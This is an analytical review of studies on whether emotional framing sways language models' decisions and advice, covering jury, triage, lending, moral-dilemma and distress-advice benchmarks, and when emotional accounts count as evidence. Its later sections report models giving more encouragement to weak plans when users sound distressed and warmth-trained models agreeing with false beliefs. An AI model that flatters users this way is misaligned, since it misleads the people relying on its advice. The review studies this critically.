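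On average across the models, about 24% of comparisons changed, far more than the 2.9% flip rate in Chun and Elkins's main run. It is hard to say how many of these changes the statements caused, because Wu does not report how often a juror's verdict changed when the same file was run twice, and GPT-4o changed its ruling just as often on identical copies of the war-crimes appeal. JuryBench used a lower temperature where possible, so its models should have varied less by chance, but its cases were also more open to argument.

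Wu also examined which features of the statements and jurors were associated with leniency. The lawyer rated each statement for emotional force and remorse. A third measure, "background fit", combined the juror's political leaning with a score for whether the defendant's background would appeal more to conservatives or to liberals, so it is closer to a measure of political affinity than of shared life history. Better fit was associated with more lenient changes in most models. Emotional force made some models more lenient and others harsher, and remorse had little effect in about half of the models. One juror played by GPT-5 Mini wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant".

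The finding about background fit depends partly on the method of analysis. When Wu let the three factors interact, fit by itself remained statistically significant for only four of the 20 models. This result makes each factor's separate contribution harder to identify, but it does not refute the simpler analysis, because the interacting terms overlap heavily.

The statements in JuryBench make factual claims as well as emotional appeals, so the benchmark does not isolate emotion as Chun and Elkins tried to do. In one example, a woman on trial for killing her partner says that he came at her with a bottle, which bears directly on self-defence. In another case, a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash acquitted a defendant who said that she had acted to protect her family from retaliation. The juror may have acquitted her because it accepted a legal excuse, not because of increased sympathy.

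Wu also gave 25 of the cases to 12 members of the US public. Their verdicts stayed at the same severity 70% of the time and became slightly harsher on average. The models' verdicts on the same cases stayed the same between 62% and 89% of the time, so people fell within the models' range. This is far from the hundredfold difference that Chun and Elkins estimate. The check was small, however, and the people gave both verdicts in turn, so some may have kept their first answer to appear consistent. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, also warn that lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks, so the result tells us little about professional decision-makers.

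### The role, the rule and the room for judgement

These experiments gave the models different roles and instructions. Posner and Saran told the models that they were judges, a role in which sympathy is supposed to play no part. Wu told each juror to "especially consider" the defendant's speech and said that the juror's background might affect the decision. A model that responds to the speech or to the defendant's background is therefore partly following instructions. Chun and Elkins, by contrast, told the model in their main prompt to ignore the narrative.

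Changing the model's role can change the result even when the case stays the same. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to assess the war-crimes judgment as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, a statistically significant sympathy effect appeared. They say this made the model more like the human judges, but they describe the scholar as more likely to approve the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which is the reverse of what the judges did. Either that description is mistaken or the effect ran in the wrong direction. In both cases, testing the model as a judge did not predict its response to the same defendant in a related role, such as preparing a memo for the judge.

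The experiments also differ in how clearly the law settles the answer. In the car-accident case, Wyoming's rule settles it once the judge knows where the accident happened. In the war-crimes appeal, a judge may reject the precedent, and in JuryBench, jurors must decide whether a defendant's account creates reasonable doubt. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 (at a temperature of 1.0) both showed a sympathy effect in the war-crimes appeal but not in the car-accident case. This fits the idea that clearer law leaves less room for sympathy, but both models applied the law correctly only half the time in the car-accident case, so careful rule-following cannot explain why they showed no sympathy effect there.

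In the war-crimes appeal, the newer models almost always upheld the conviction when the precedent favoured it, whoever the defendant was. Sympathy effects appeared mainly when the precedent favoured overturning the conviction. Posner and Saran suggest that in those cases the models' general tendency to uphold conflicted with the law, which left the outcome open enough for sympathy to matter. The cases in JuryBench are even more open by design. On average, the most common verdict in a case accounted for only 64.5% of the decisions, and only three of the 500 cases produced a unanimous verdict.

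## Where framing does change what models decide or advise

Models seem easier to sway when a case leaves room for judgement, as JuryBench and the war-crimes appeal suggest. Other researchers have tested models on tasks even less bound by fixed rules: moral dilemmas, gambles, medical advice and conversations with people in distress. Some report that framing changes a large share of decisions, which at first seems to contradict the near-zero drift that Chun and Elkins measured.

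### Three kinds of framing in FRAGILE

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 choices between two options. The choices cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between duties, such as those to an employer and to a family. About two-thirds are conflicts between duties. The prompt describes the situation, the options and the required format, but usually gives no rule for choosing. The model answers with a single label and gives no reasons.

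The researchers then rewrote the choices in three ways:

- Value-laden narration retells the situation so that one value stands out. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" if the value is care for others, or "a contested idea raising an open debate" if it is independent thought.
- Time-based framing describes one option in terms of its immediate effects and the other in terms of its long-term effects.
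- Vivid narration turns one option into an action scene.

The main measure is again the flip rate, here the share of choices where the model's decision changes after the rewrite. Some decisions change after any rewording, so Hwang and colleagues also tested paraphrases that added no framing. The table averages their results for three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Kind of framing | Flips after framing | Flips after mere rewording | Difference in points |
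|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 41.1% | 20.3% | +20.8 |
| Time-based framing | 30.4% | 19.7% | +10.7 |
| Vivid narration | 13.3% | 14.6% | −1.3 |

The flip rate was 28.6% for Llama, 21.9% for Mistral and 32.3% for Qwen, an average of 27.6%. The headline result gives the average as 28.6%, which is the figure for Llama alone. On either average, rewording alone would account for well over half of these flips. Two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were also most sensitive to value-laden narration and least to vivid narration.

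Vivid narration is the closest of the three to a moving letter, and it changed decisions about as often as a paraphrase did. This agrees with Chun and Elkins's result, even though the models here had no explicit rule to follow. However, the vivid texts are concrete rather than sad, and so unlikely to arouse pity. In one example, a clerk "snaps an alert into your hands" instead of handing it over.

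Value-laden narration may have a larger effect because it suggests which consideration should decide the matter. A lender's rule already makes the credit score the deciding criterion, so a letter about care and compassion doesn't change it. Without a rule, the description of the situation can supply the criterion.

### How much of the effect is framing?

To make the test demanding, Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option each model chose, then used framing that favoured the other one. The flip rate therefore estimates how often a model switches when the framing opposes its first choice, which is probably more often than it would switch after an ordinary letter. *FRAGILE*, a conference version of the work, reports that the flips consistently follow the framing's intended direction. But there were only two options, and the framing always favoured the one the model had rejected, so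 almost any switch, even a random one, would count as following the framing.

The rewriting also probably changed the facts in some cases. Three human raters gave the rewritten texts an average of 4.5 to 4.8 out of 5 for preserving the facts, but two of the examples that received full marks from the benchmark's quality check contain substantial changes. In a moral dilemma about sacrificing a child, a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization" becomes a "certain and absolute" one. In a budget decision, money for a community's "immediate needs" becomes money for its "enduring needs", which is a different policy.

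This problem is most serious in triage, where time-based framing had its largest effect. The three main models changed 55% to 79% of their decisions there, and both commercial models changed more than 60%. Triage nurses have to assess urgency, so if one description makes a patient's need sound immediate and another makes it sound remote, a model that changes its decision may be responding to a relevant fact. The figures for value-laden and time-based framing therefore probably overstate the effect of framing alone.

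Llama-3.1-70B changed about 86% of its decisions, at almost the same rate for all three kinds of framing. Random answers would change only about half the time, so an error in how the researchers matched the answers is a more likely explanation than extreme suggestibility.

### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which revises an internal representation of the text. Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the representation at a given layer into scores for possible next words. The model normally does this only after the last layer. Doing it at an earlier layer shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

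At each layer, they measured how far framing changed the lead of the option the model originally preferred:

shift = (lead with framing) − (lead without framing)

The lead is the preferred option's score minus the other option's score. If the preferred option leads by 3 without framing and trails by 1 with it, the shift is −4 and the decision flips.

In the early and middle layers, choices that would flip looked much like those that would not. The difference appeared mainly in the last few layers, though it began somewhat earlier for value-laden narration. Time-based framing made words such as "immediate" and "instantly" more prominent, while vivid narration did the same for words such as "tie", which suggests indecision. Value-laden narration had no clear effect on individual words.

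Hwang and colleagues conclude that framing acts late, near the point of decision. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the flipped choices are by definition those for which the final scores changed, so a difference has to appear by the last layer whatever its origin. The framing could have affected the model earlier in a form that the logit lens does not detect.

### Instructions that were meant to help

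An institution would probably first try telling the model to be objective. When Hwang and colleagues did this, the flip rate rose to 50–53% in all three models. Asking the model to reason before answering also raised the rate, to 58% for Qwen.

The instructions may have produced these numbers by changing the models' decisions in general, rather than by making the models more suggestible to framing. A flip rate of about 50% is what we would expect if the new answers were unrelated to the original ones. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts also shift the models' answers to the unframed versions.

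An instruction to decide according to values worked better, but only in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. There it lowered the flip rate by 7.8 points for Llama, 10.3 for Qwen and 0.9 for Mistral. Similar instructions at the beginning or end of the user's message helped only Qwen, and by less. This is consistent with models giving more weight to the developer's instructions, but Mistral's rate barely changed, so an institution could not rely on such an instruction.

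The researchers' own method, VALIGN, combines a value instruction with changes to the model's internal state. If *h* is that state at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, VALIGN computes

*h\** = *h* + α*w*

*h′* = *h\** − Σ (*h\** · *v*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

The vector *w* comes from the model's activity when it describes its own values, and α sets how strongly to add it. The four vectors *v*ᵢ are the directions in which time-based and vivid framing change the state most. Subtracting the state's component along each of them removes whatever part of the framing's effect lies in those directions.

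VALIGN reduced the flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. Its effect on accuracy was mixed, which shows that a method can make a model steadier and still make its decisions worse. In triage, accuracy rose by as much as 8.2 points compared with the framed versions. In conflicts of duty, Mistral's accuracy fell by 18.8 points under value-laden narration, and Llama's fell by 4.9 to 14.3 points, depending on the framing.

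### Questions with a right answer

FRAGILE covers several kinds of task. The remaining studies are easier to order by how much the task itself determines the answer, with exam questions at one end.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests, including school mathematics, medical exams and social reasoning. The sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and one read "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The main experiment used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature 0.

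In most combinations of model and test, accuracy hardly changed. On the mathematics problems, where the researchers report results for four models, adding a sentence at the start never changed accuracy by more than 1.8 points. When they also paraphrased the problem, accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. As in FRAGILE, changing the wording of the task mattered more than adding emotion to it, though some paraphrases may have made the problems less clear.

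On the medical questions, changing "I am sad" to "I am very sad" or "I am extremely sad" made little difference. Emotional sentences written by four graduate students had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Social reasoning questions, which cover people's intentions and reactions, were the main exception to the general stability. On these questions, the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

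Emotional framing can change answers to individual questions even when its average effect is small. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate program, EmotionRL, to choose an emotion for each question based on which emotions had led to correct answers in training. It produced somewhat better results than using the same emotion for every question did on average, so the changes were at least partly predictable.

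The study is less informative about hardship letters than its title might suggest. The sentences were only a few words long and mostly expressed a reaction to the question. None gave the model a reason to favour one answer over another, which an account of a family about to lose its home might do.

### Gambles and induced emotion

A gamble has clear numbers, but they do not dictate a choice. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 10% chance of $100 is cautious, not mistaken. The gamble's expected value exceeds the certain amount by

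Δ*EV* = *pG* − *S* = 0.1 × $100 − $5 = $5

where *p* is the probability of winning, *G* the prize and *S* the certain amount.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used such choices to compare two ways of inducing emotion in a model: telling it in the prompt to act as if it felt afraid, angry or sad, and steering its internal activity towards the emotion. Most of the results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering.

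Without an induced emotion, the model took the gamble almost exactly when its expected value was higher than the certain amount. When prompted to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When prompted to be angry, it sometimes gambled even when the certain amount was worth more. Steering had smaller and less reliable but more humanlike effects. A model steered towards fear became more cautious while still responding to the size of the possible gain.

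The difference also appeared in the model's written reasoning. After a fear prompt, a larger version of the model wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, then worked out what a frightened person would choose. Strong steering produced panicky reasoning that, in the published example, was so confused that the model lost track of the question.

An instruction to act afraid is more like the direct order in Chun and Elkins's experiments than like their hardship stories, because the model changes its choice when someone asks it to play a part. Applicants do not normally tell the underwriter how to feel, so the extreme results are little evidence of how applicants' letters affect a model. But the results do matter to an institution that gives its model a personality. A lender that instructs a model to be deeply sympathetic may change the model's decisions as well as its tone.

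Outside gambling, the results were less consistent. When Tak and colleagues induced anger, the model recommended harsher punishment in legal cases, as angry people tend to do. But neither anger nor sadness made it rely noticeably more on stereotypes. In decisions about welfare assistance, the prompts had no consistent effect. Steering towards either anger or sadness made the model more generous, whereas people in earlier experiments gave less when angry. The emotional effects were most stable in structured choices such as gambles. Clear numbers alone therefore do not protect a decision, though in the mortgage case the model also has a rule.

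They also cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who reported that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making. That finding covers more than emotional framing, but it is another reason not to expect stability where no rule determines the answer.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* examines a longer series of choices, the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money over time because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 and come out ahead. The player can discover this only by trying them. Before the game, the model imagined and described a scene that would evoke a particular emotion, and this description stayed in the conversation.

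On average, emotion had no significant effect on how well the models played, but anger changed how some of them explored. In the simplest set-up, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier in the anger condition, a large effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-oss-20b settled later. Neither change led to significantly better or worse choices in the next stage of the game, so measuring only final scores would have missed both effects.

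### Medical advice without a written rule

Chun and Elkins's triage rule depends on a measured blood oxygen level. Most patients who describe their symptoms in a message do not have this measurement, so whoever reads the message has to judge how serious it sounds.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with questions that patients had posted online, summaries of cancer patients' cases and other medical scenarios. For each one, five models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered many of the same questions, and no physician saw more than one version of a case. The study took the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the correct answer.

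GPT-4o then rewrote the scenarios. Some new versions changed or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient's language more emotional and colloquial, or more anxious and hesitant. The researchers changed the tone only in the online questions and the cancer cases.

GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time on the original versions, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). With emotional, colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never lost more than 3.6 points, but it started with the lowest accuracy.

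The largest drops may not be entirely due to tone. If the starting figure of 91.7% covers all four sets of scenarios, the comparison also reflects any difference in difficulty between those four sets and the two whose tone was changed. The new tone could also have altered the medical content, since a patient who says that a pain is killing them has arguably described a worse pain.

Gourabathina and colleagues address both problems in a further analysis. They kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority gave the same answer before and after the rewrite, and compared each rewritten case with its original. Averaged over the changes of gender and tone, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Llama-3.3-70B 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8 points, but this is little evidence of their stability because the cases were chosen for an unchanged physician majority.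 The models' losses are more informative because they show models changing their advice on cases where the rewrite gave physicians no reason to change theirs.

The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians, and rewriting the case tended to make this worse. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) similarly reports that clinicians' treatment recommendations changed less than the models' did when the patient's gender or the writing style changed.

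In this task, the professionals appear to be steadier than the models, which reverses the comparison in the argument's first two premises. However, none of the five models was among the leading models of late 2026, and the averages do not separate emotional language from other changes such as slang or gender.

### Advice to someone in distress

Rules constrain a model least when a person asks it whether a plan is wise. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* describes three plans: quitting an office job to become a writer, borrowing money to expand an online shop, and moving abroad to study. All three are based on little evidence. For example, the would-be writer has about 500 followers, earns $75 a month from writing and has six months of savings.

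The experiment presented each plan in three ways. In the "cold" condition, the user gave all the facts in one message. In the neutral condition, the user spread them over several messages. The distress condition used the same facts and number of messages as the neutral one, but the user also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. In every condition, the user then asked the model for approval and, after it replied, asked it to just say that things would be fine.

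Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 according to how strongly they encouraged the plan. The average score was 12.2 in the cold condition, 18.6 in the neutral condition and 31.5 in the distress condition. The difference between neutral and distress was 12.9 points, with a 95% interval from 6.1 to 19.7. This is a medium effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.51). Both conditions had the same number of messages, so conversation length cannot explain the difference.

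| Model | Neutral | Distress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

More expensive models did not reliably do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the largest change, while Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly more cautious, though not significantly so. In one reply, Opus asked a distressed user whether their conviction came from wanting to go or wanting to escape. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked unaffected in the first round of data, because many of their replies were empty or cut off. The effect appeared only after the researchers fixed this and collected the replies again.

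A score of 31.5 still means that the typical reply contained more caution than encouragement. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the halfway mark. The scale also combines kindness and approval in one score. Supportive tone is one of its eight items, each worth up to four points, so going from no support to full support on that item alone would add 12.5 points to the 100-point score, nearly as much as the whole average effect. A model could therefore score higher by comforting the user while giving the same warning. Comparing only the items about warnings would show whether the advice itself became weaker.

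Some of the added emotion may also have been relevant. Burnout is a reason to consider leaving a job, even if it does not make writing a better source of income. The study counts any increase in encouragement as a failing, which is reasonable for plans this weak but not for every decision.

Training may strengthen these effects. The same paper describes work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained models to sound warmer and found that they agreed more with users' false beliefs, especially when the users expressed emotion. This happened even though there was a correct answer, so having one does not always keep a model that has learned to be agreeable from agreeing with a false belief. Unemotional pressure can also affect answers. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered medical questions less accurately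 when the prompt included someone else's opinion, stated assertively.

### A pattern that fits both sets of results

The studies are easiest to reconcile if models stay stable in large part because they have explicit criteria. Chun and Elkins gave their models a threshold and found almost no drift. The exam questions had no written rule, but each had a correct answer, and emotional sentences barely changed accuracy. Effects were larger when models had to judge how serious a patient's message sounded or whether a stranger's plan was wise. Chun and Elkins's ambiguous cases fit this explanation, since the largest shift came from a rule about "substantial progress".

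The other obvious difference is that the models that encouraged premature decisions were talking to the person concerned over several messages, whereas a model judging a loan file gives one verdict. But framing can matter without a conversation, as it did in FRAGILE and the medical scenarios, which also asked for single answers. Spreading the same facts over several messages had no clear effect without emotion. Encouragement rose by 6.4 points between the cold and neutral conditions, which could be chance.

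The pattern has exceptions. Llama-3-8B's decisions shifted on immigration cases with fixed requirements, while Claude Opus 4.8 remained stable when giving open-ended advice. In FRAGILE, vivid narration had little effect even on moral dilemmas. Stability therefore depends on the model and the kind of framing as well as on whether the task has fixed rules.

The explanation also rests on comparisons between studies that differ in many ways at once, including the models, the emotional texts and what counts as a change. Several parts of it still need a direct test:

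- No experiment described here has kept the facts and the emotional text the same while adding or removing the criterion itself. Chun and Elkins removed the rule against hardship stories, but the credit threshold remained. Their ambiguous cases changed the facts along with the clarity of the rules.
- None has asked the same model for both a verdict and open-ended advice on the same case.
- None has let an applicant plead with a model over several messages while a fixed rule stood in its instructions. Many institutions would use a chatbot in just this way.
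- None has compared an applicant who speaks to the model directly with one whose letter reaches it in a file. Training rewards models for pleasing the user, so the same words might have more influence when they come from the user.

Researchers could use the mortgage case to test all four. They could give a model the applicant with a score of 672 and vary the standard from "at least 680" through "about 680" and "a sound credit history" to no standard at all. They could also present the hardship story as a letter or as a conversation, and ask for a decision or for advice. If the story's influence grew steadily as the standard became vaguer, explicit criteria would probably explain the stability. If its influence grew only when the applicant spoke to the model, the story could sway a lender's chatbot even when the lender's rule is clear.

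## When an emotional account is also evidence

Chun and Elkins wrote their emotional narratives to have no bearing on the decision, so any change in the decision was an error. Outside a benchmark, a sentence often conveys both distress and relevant information. A mother who says in tears that her son didn't recognise her this morning is describing a symptom. A system that disregards the sentence because it is emotional also misses the symptom. Under the benchmark's own triage rules, documented new confusion is enough to give a patient priority.

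A model that leaves emotional accounts out of its decisions may be leaving out evidence. Even an account that mentions no symptom can be informative, because people tend to be more alarmed when something is wrong.

### What a parent's alarm is worth

Suppose that 5% of children who arrive at an emergency room with a certain complaint and normal vital signs turn out to be critically ill. Suppose also that a parent is three times as likely to be alarmed if the child is critically ill as if the child is not. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. To find the risk for a child whose parent is alarmed, multiply the odds of critical illness by it:

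odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 3 ≈ 0.158

Odds of 0.158 correspond to a probability of 0.158 ÷ 1.158, or about 13.6%. The same result is easier to see with 1,000 such children, assuming that 60% of the parents of critically ill children are alarmed and 20% of the other parents are.

| | Parent alarmed | Parent not alarmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 30 | 20 | 50 |
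| Not critically ill | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 children with alarmed parents, 30 are critically ill, which is 13.6%. Of the 780 others, 20 are, or about 2.6%.

If the hospital sends a senior doctor to any child whose risk is at least 10%, a model that ignores the alarm estimates every child's risk at 5%, sends nobody, and misses all 50 critically ill children. A model that uses the alarm sends a doctor to 220 children and finds 30 of the 50, so 190 of the reviews are unnecessary. A threshold of 10% implies that the hospital considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary review. By that standard, ignoring the alarm is as bad as 450 unnecessary reviews (50 × 9), and using it is as bad as 370 (190 + 20 × 9).

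The first model would do perfectly on a test of stability, since its decision is the same whether the parent is frantic or calm. Stability costs nothing only when the narrative *n* adds no information about the outcome once the facts *x* are known:

*P*(critically ill | *x*, *n*) = *P*(critically ill | *x*)

Chun and Elkins built their cases to satisfy this condition, but the alarmed parent violates it.

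Leaving the child waiting is correct under the benchmark's triage rules, which exclude subjective distress unless an objective finding already justifies priority. The decision is still wrong because the rules are at fault, and a more stable model would only apply them more reliably.

### How much caregivers' concern predicted in Melbourne

The likelihood ratio of three was an assumption, but researchers in Melbourne have measured something close to it. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff in an emergency department and on children's wards asked caregivers, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" Once a child had been through triage, staff put this question to the caregiver each time they were about to measure the child's vital signs. Over 26 months they recorded nearly 190,000 answers about more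 than 24,000 children, and fewer than 5% were yes. Among children whose caregivers reported concern, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the rest.

*Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, a review on the paediatric clinicians' website Don't Forget the Bubbles, gives enough detail to calculate a likelihood ratio. Of 24,239 children, 4,721 had a caregiver who said yes at least once. Together with the intensive-care rates, these figures imply that about 48% of the children who went to intensive care had a worried caregiver, compared with about 19% of those who did not. The ratio is roughly 2.6, close to the assumed value of three.

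However, some of that information was already available from other sources. After the researchers adjusted for abnormal vital signs, age, triage category and other factors, the odds of intensive care were 1.72 times as high for children whose caregivers were worried (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11). This figure is more relevant because the child in the example has normal vital signs. If a fifth of caregivers are worried, as in Melbourne, an odds ratio of 1.72 gives a child from the 5% group a risk of about 7.4% when the parent is worried. That is below the 10% threshold, so the parent's worry would not change the decision. It would change the decision for children whose risk on the other evidence was already between about 7% and 10%.

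The adjusted figure could be too low, because a nurse may assign a more urgent triage category after hearing from the parent, and adjusting for the category then removes part of the parent's contribution. It could also be too high. Staff followed escalation procedures when a caregiver was worried, which could itself have led to some admissions to intensive care. Sicker children also tend to stay longer, so their caregivers had more chances to say they were worried. The study took place at one hospital, did not adjust for chronic illness, and had a recorded answer for only a third of eligible visits.

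In 1,898 cases with both a worried caregiver and abnormal vital signs, the worry came first 19% of the time, by a median of 7.3 hours. A system that used only vital signs would have had no basis for acting during those hours. Mills and colleagues also report that caregiver concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any single abnormal vital sign was.

### A right to a second look

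Hospitals in England now have to treat such concerns as a reason to act. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes a scheme named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns. Staff must ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, families and staff can also request a rapid review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. The standard NHS contract requires all NHS trusts to have these arrangements in place by 31 March 2027.

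Between September 2024 and May 2026, people made 16,160 calls under the scheme, and 4,986 of them (31%) concerned acute deterioration. In 2,965 of those cases, the patient's treatment changed. Hospitals in England also use early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal measurements such as heart rate and temperature. In the year to May 2026, 82% of the calls about acute deterioration came when the score would not have triggered a response. Of these, 14% led to a transfer of care and 55% to some other change in treatment.

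When a high score has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the family has less reason to call, so the calls come disproportionately from cases the score did not flag. The figures therefore don't show that the score misses 82% of deteriorating patients. They also don't show what would have happened without the calls, because there was no comparison group. Still, more than two-thirds of the calls in cases the score did not flag led to a change in care, which would be surprising if families were only expressing anxiety.

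The scheme also shows that an institution can take an emotional account seriously without letting it decide the case, since a worried relative can obtain a review but not a bed in intensive care. The benchmark's triage nurse can only prioritise the patient or make them wait, and has no option to check the account.

### What triage rules count

Chun and Elkins modelled their triage rules on the Emergency Severity Index, which 94% of US emergency departments use. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) explains how nurses sort patients into five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. One question for level 2 is whether the patient is in severe pain or distress, physical or psychological. An acute grief reaction or distress after a sexual assault may qualify. The benchmark's rule against considering subjective distress therefore conflicts with the system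 it is based on.

Nurses using the Index compare what a patient reports with what they observe. A pain rating of 7 out of 10 or higher makes a patient a candidate for level 2, but whether the patient belongs there also depends on the likely cause of the pain. Someone with an injured limb and no damage to nerves or blood vessels can receive ice and painkillers and wait, even with a rating of 10. A patient whose severe pain comes from cancer or a sickle cell crisis should go to level 2.

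This also complicates the benchmark's breathing case, in which the patient's listed measurements are normal. Nurses using the Index also look for signs such as wheezing or an inability to speak more than two or three words at a time, which none of the benchmark's rules cover. If a real patient's emotional message described such signs, it could justify a closer look.

The Index's question is about the patient's own distress, so it gives a nurse no reason to move a patient up the queue just because a relative is upset. But what the relative has noticed can matter, because nurses need a good history. For example, the Emergency Nurses Association identifies inadequate history-taking as a major cause of diagnostic errors with abdominal pain.

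### When a lender has to consider an explanation

The benchmark's underwriter must exclude hardship narratives, but US law generally lets lenders consider them and sometimes requires lenders to consider an applicant's explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may generally consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis such as race or sex (CFPB, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*).

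A lender that takes credit history into account must also consider, if the applicant asks, any information the applicant presents that "tends to indicate" that the history does not accurately reflect their creditworthiness. Official commentary lets lenders limit the types of credit history they consider, provided they apply the limits to all applicants without regard to sex, marital status or any other prohibited basis. But a lender that would count a type of record when a credit bureau reports it must also consider the same type of information when the applicant supplies it.

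Suppose the mortgage applicant with a score of 672 asks the lender to consider a letter. A letter that describes only insecure housing and personal danger gives no reason to think the score is misleading. An equally emotional letter may well give one if it explains that the missed payments date from a four-month stay in hospital and encloses proof of two years of on-time rent payments since.

The lender could consider the explanation in the letter, conclude that the score is still a fair guide, and refuse the loan. But if its model discards the whole letter as a hardship narrative, the lender may not have considered the explanation. The list of ignored material that the benchmark requires could then become evidence that the lender failed in its duty.

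### Testimony in asylum cases

In asylum cases, the applicant's story may be the only evidence. People who flee persecution often leave without documents, and a government that tortures prisoners is unlikely to provide proof of it. *Assessment of Applications for International Protection*, a chapter of a 2011 EU directive, does not require confirmation of undocumented statements if the applicant meets several conditions. These include making a genuine effort to support the claim, submitting all the relevant material available and explaining any gaps. The statements must also be coherent, plausible and consistent with what is known about the applicant's country. A 2024 regulation replaces the directive.

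US immigration judges also assess whether the applicant is credible, partly by checking whether the applicant's statements are consistent with one another and with the rest of the evidence (Board of Immigration Appeals, 2025). They may rely on an inconsistency even if it is not central to the claim, but they must give "specific and cogent reasons" for disbelieving someone. The statute also lets them consider the applicant's demeanour, so how a person tells the story can count, although demeanour is a doubtful guide to honesty.

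Neither approach lets a decision-maker set testimony aside because it is harrowing. An account of torture is both the most emotional part of the file and its central factual claim. A model could still be usefully stable by giving the same events the same weight whether the applicant describes them flatly or in tears, but not by ignoring the account.

Chun and Elkins avoided this problem by testing only the 365-day filing deadline, where accounts of torture made no difference to the models' decisions. But US regulations allow late applications in extraordinary circumstances, which can include the effects of past persecution or violent harm on the applicant's health. In a real case, the account of torture could be the evidence for an exception to the deadline, so disregarding it could be a serious error, even though it was correct under the simplified rule.

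### Whether models respond when the facts change

Ignoring irrelevant emotion would be less of a concern if models reliably noticed relevant facts. Models passed 82.2% of the benchmark's changed-evidence checks overall, but the results varied greatly between cases:

- In four financial and medical cases, the pass rate was between 97% and 100%.
- In the late-exam case, it was 44.1%.
- In the deadline-extension case, it was 55.3%.

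These six rates average almost exactly 82.2%, which suggests that the check covered only six of the nine cases. If so, the two academic cases account for nearly all the failures.

Chun and Elkins attribute the failures to the difficulty of the academic cases, which depend on what they describe as a marginal judgement about whether a document counts as adequate proof. They see no sign of general rigidity, and the near-perfect results elsewhere support their explanation. Some of the failures may also be due to the answer key. The academic rules require external verification for late appeals, and separately require either the finished assignment or a dated draft showing substantial progress. If the changed file added a doctor's note but no assignment, a model that still refused the appeal could have been applying the second requirement.

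Models updated almost perfectly when the new fact was a number, but only about half the time when it was a document whose significance they had to judge. The facts in a letter usually require that kind of judgment, so the evidence that models can update is weakest for the sort of information that emotional accounts contain.

Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3-0324 agreed on every decision in the comparison of emotional and neutral files, but Grok passed only 66.4% of the checks with changed facts, while DeepSeek passed 94.8%. A model that always passed four of six cases and always failed the other two would score about the same as Grok. An institution that tested only for stability could not have distinguished the two models.

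In one of the benchmark's later experiments, another model wrote stronger narratives for Chun and Elkins, nine of which hinted at relevant evidence without stating it. Those nine shifted approvals by 0.3 points, with an interval of about seven points on either side. Chun and Elkins count this as stability, which is reasonable because the rules did not allow such hints to decide the case. But if a real letter hints that the credit record is wrong, a careful underwriter asks for more information. The models had only two options and could not ask, so the experiment can't show whether they noticed a reason to ask.

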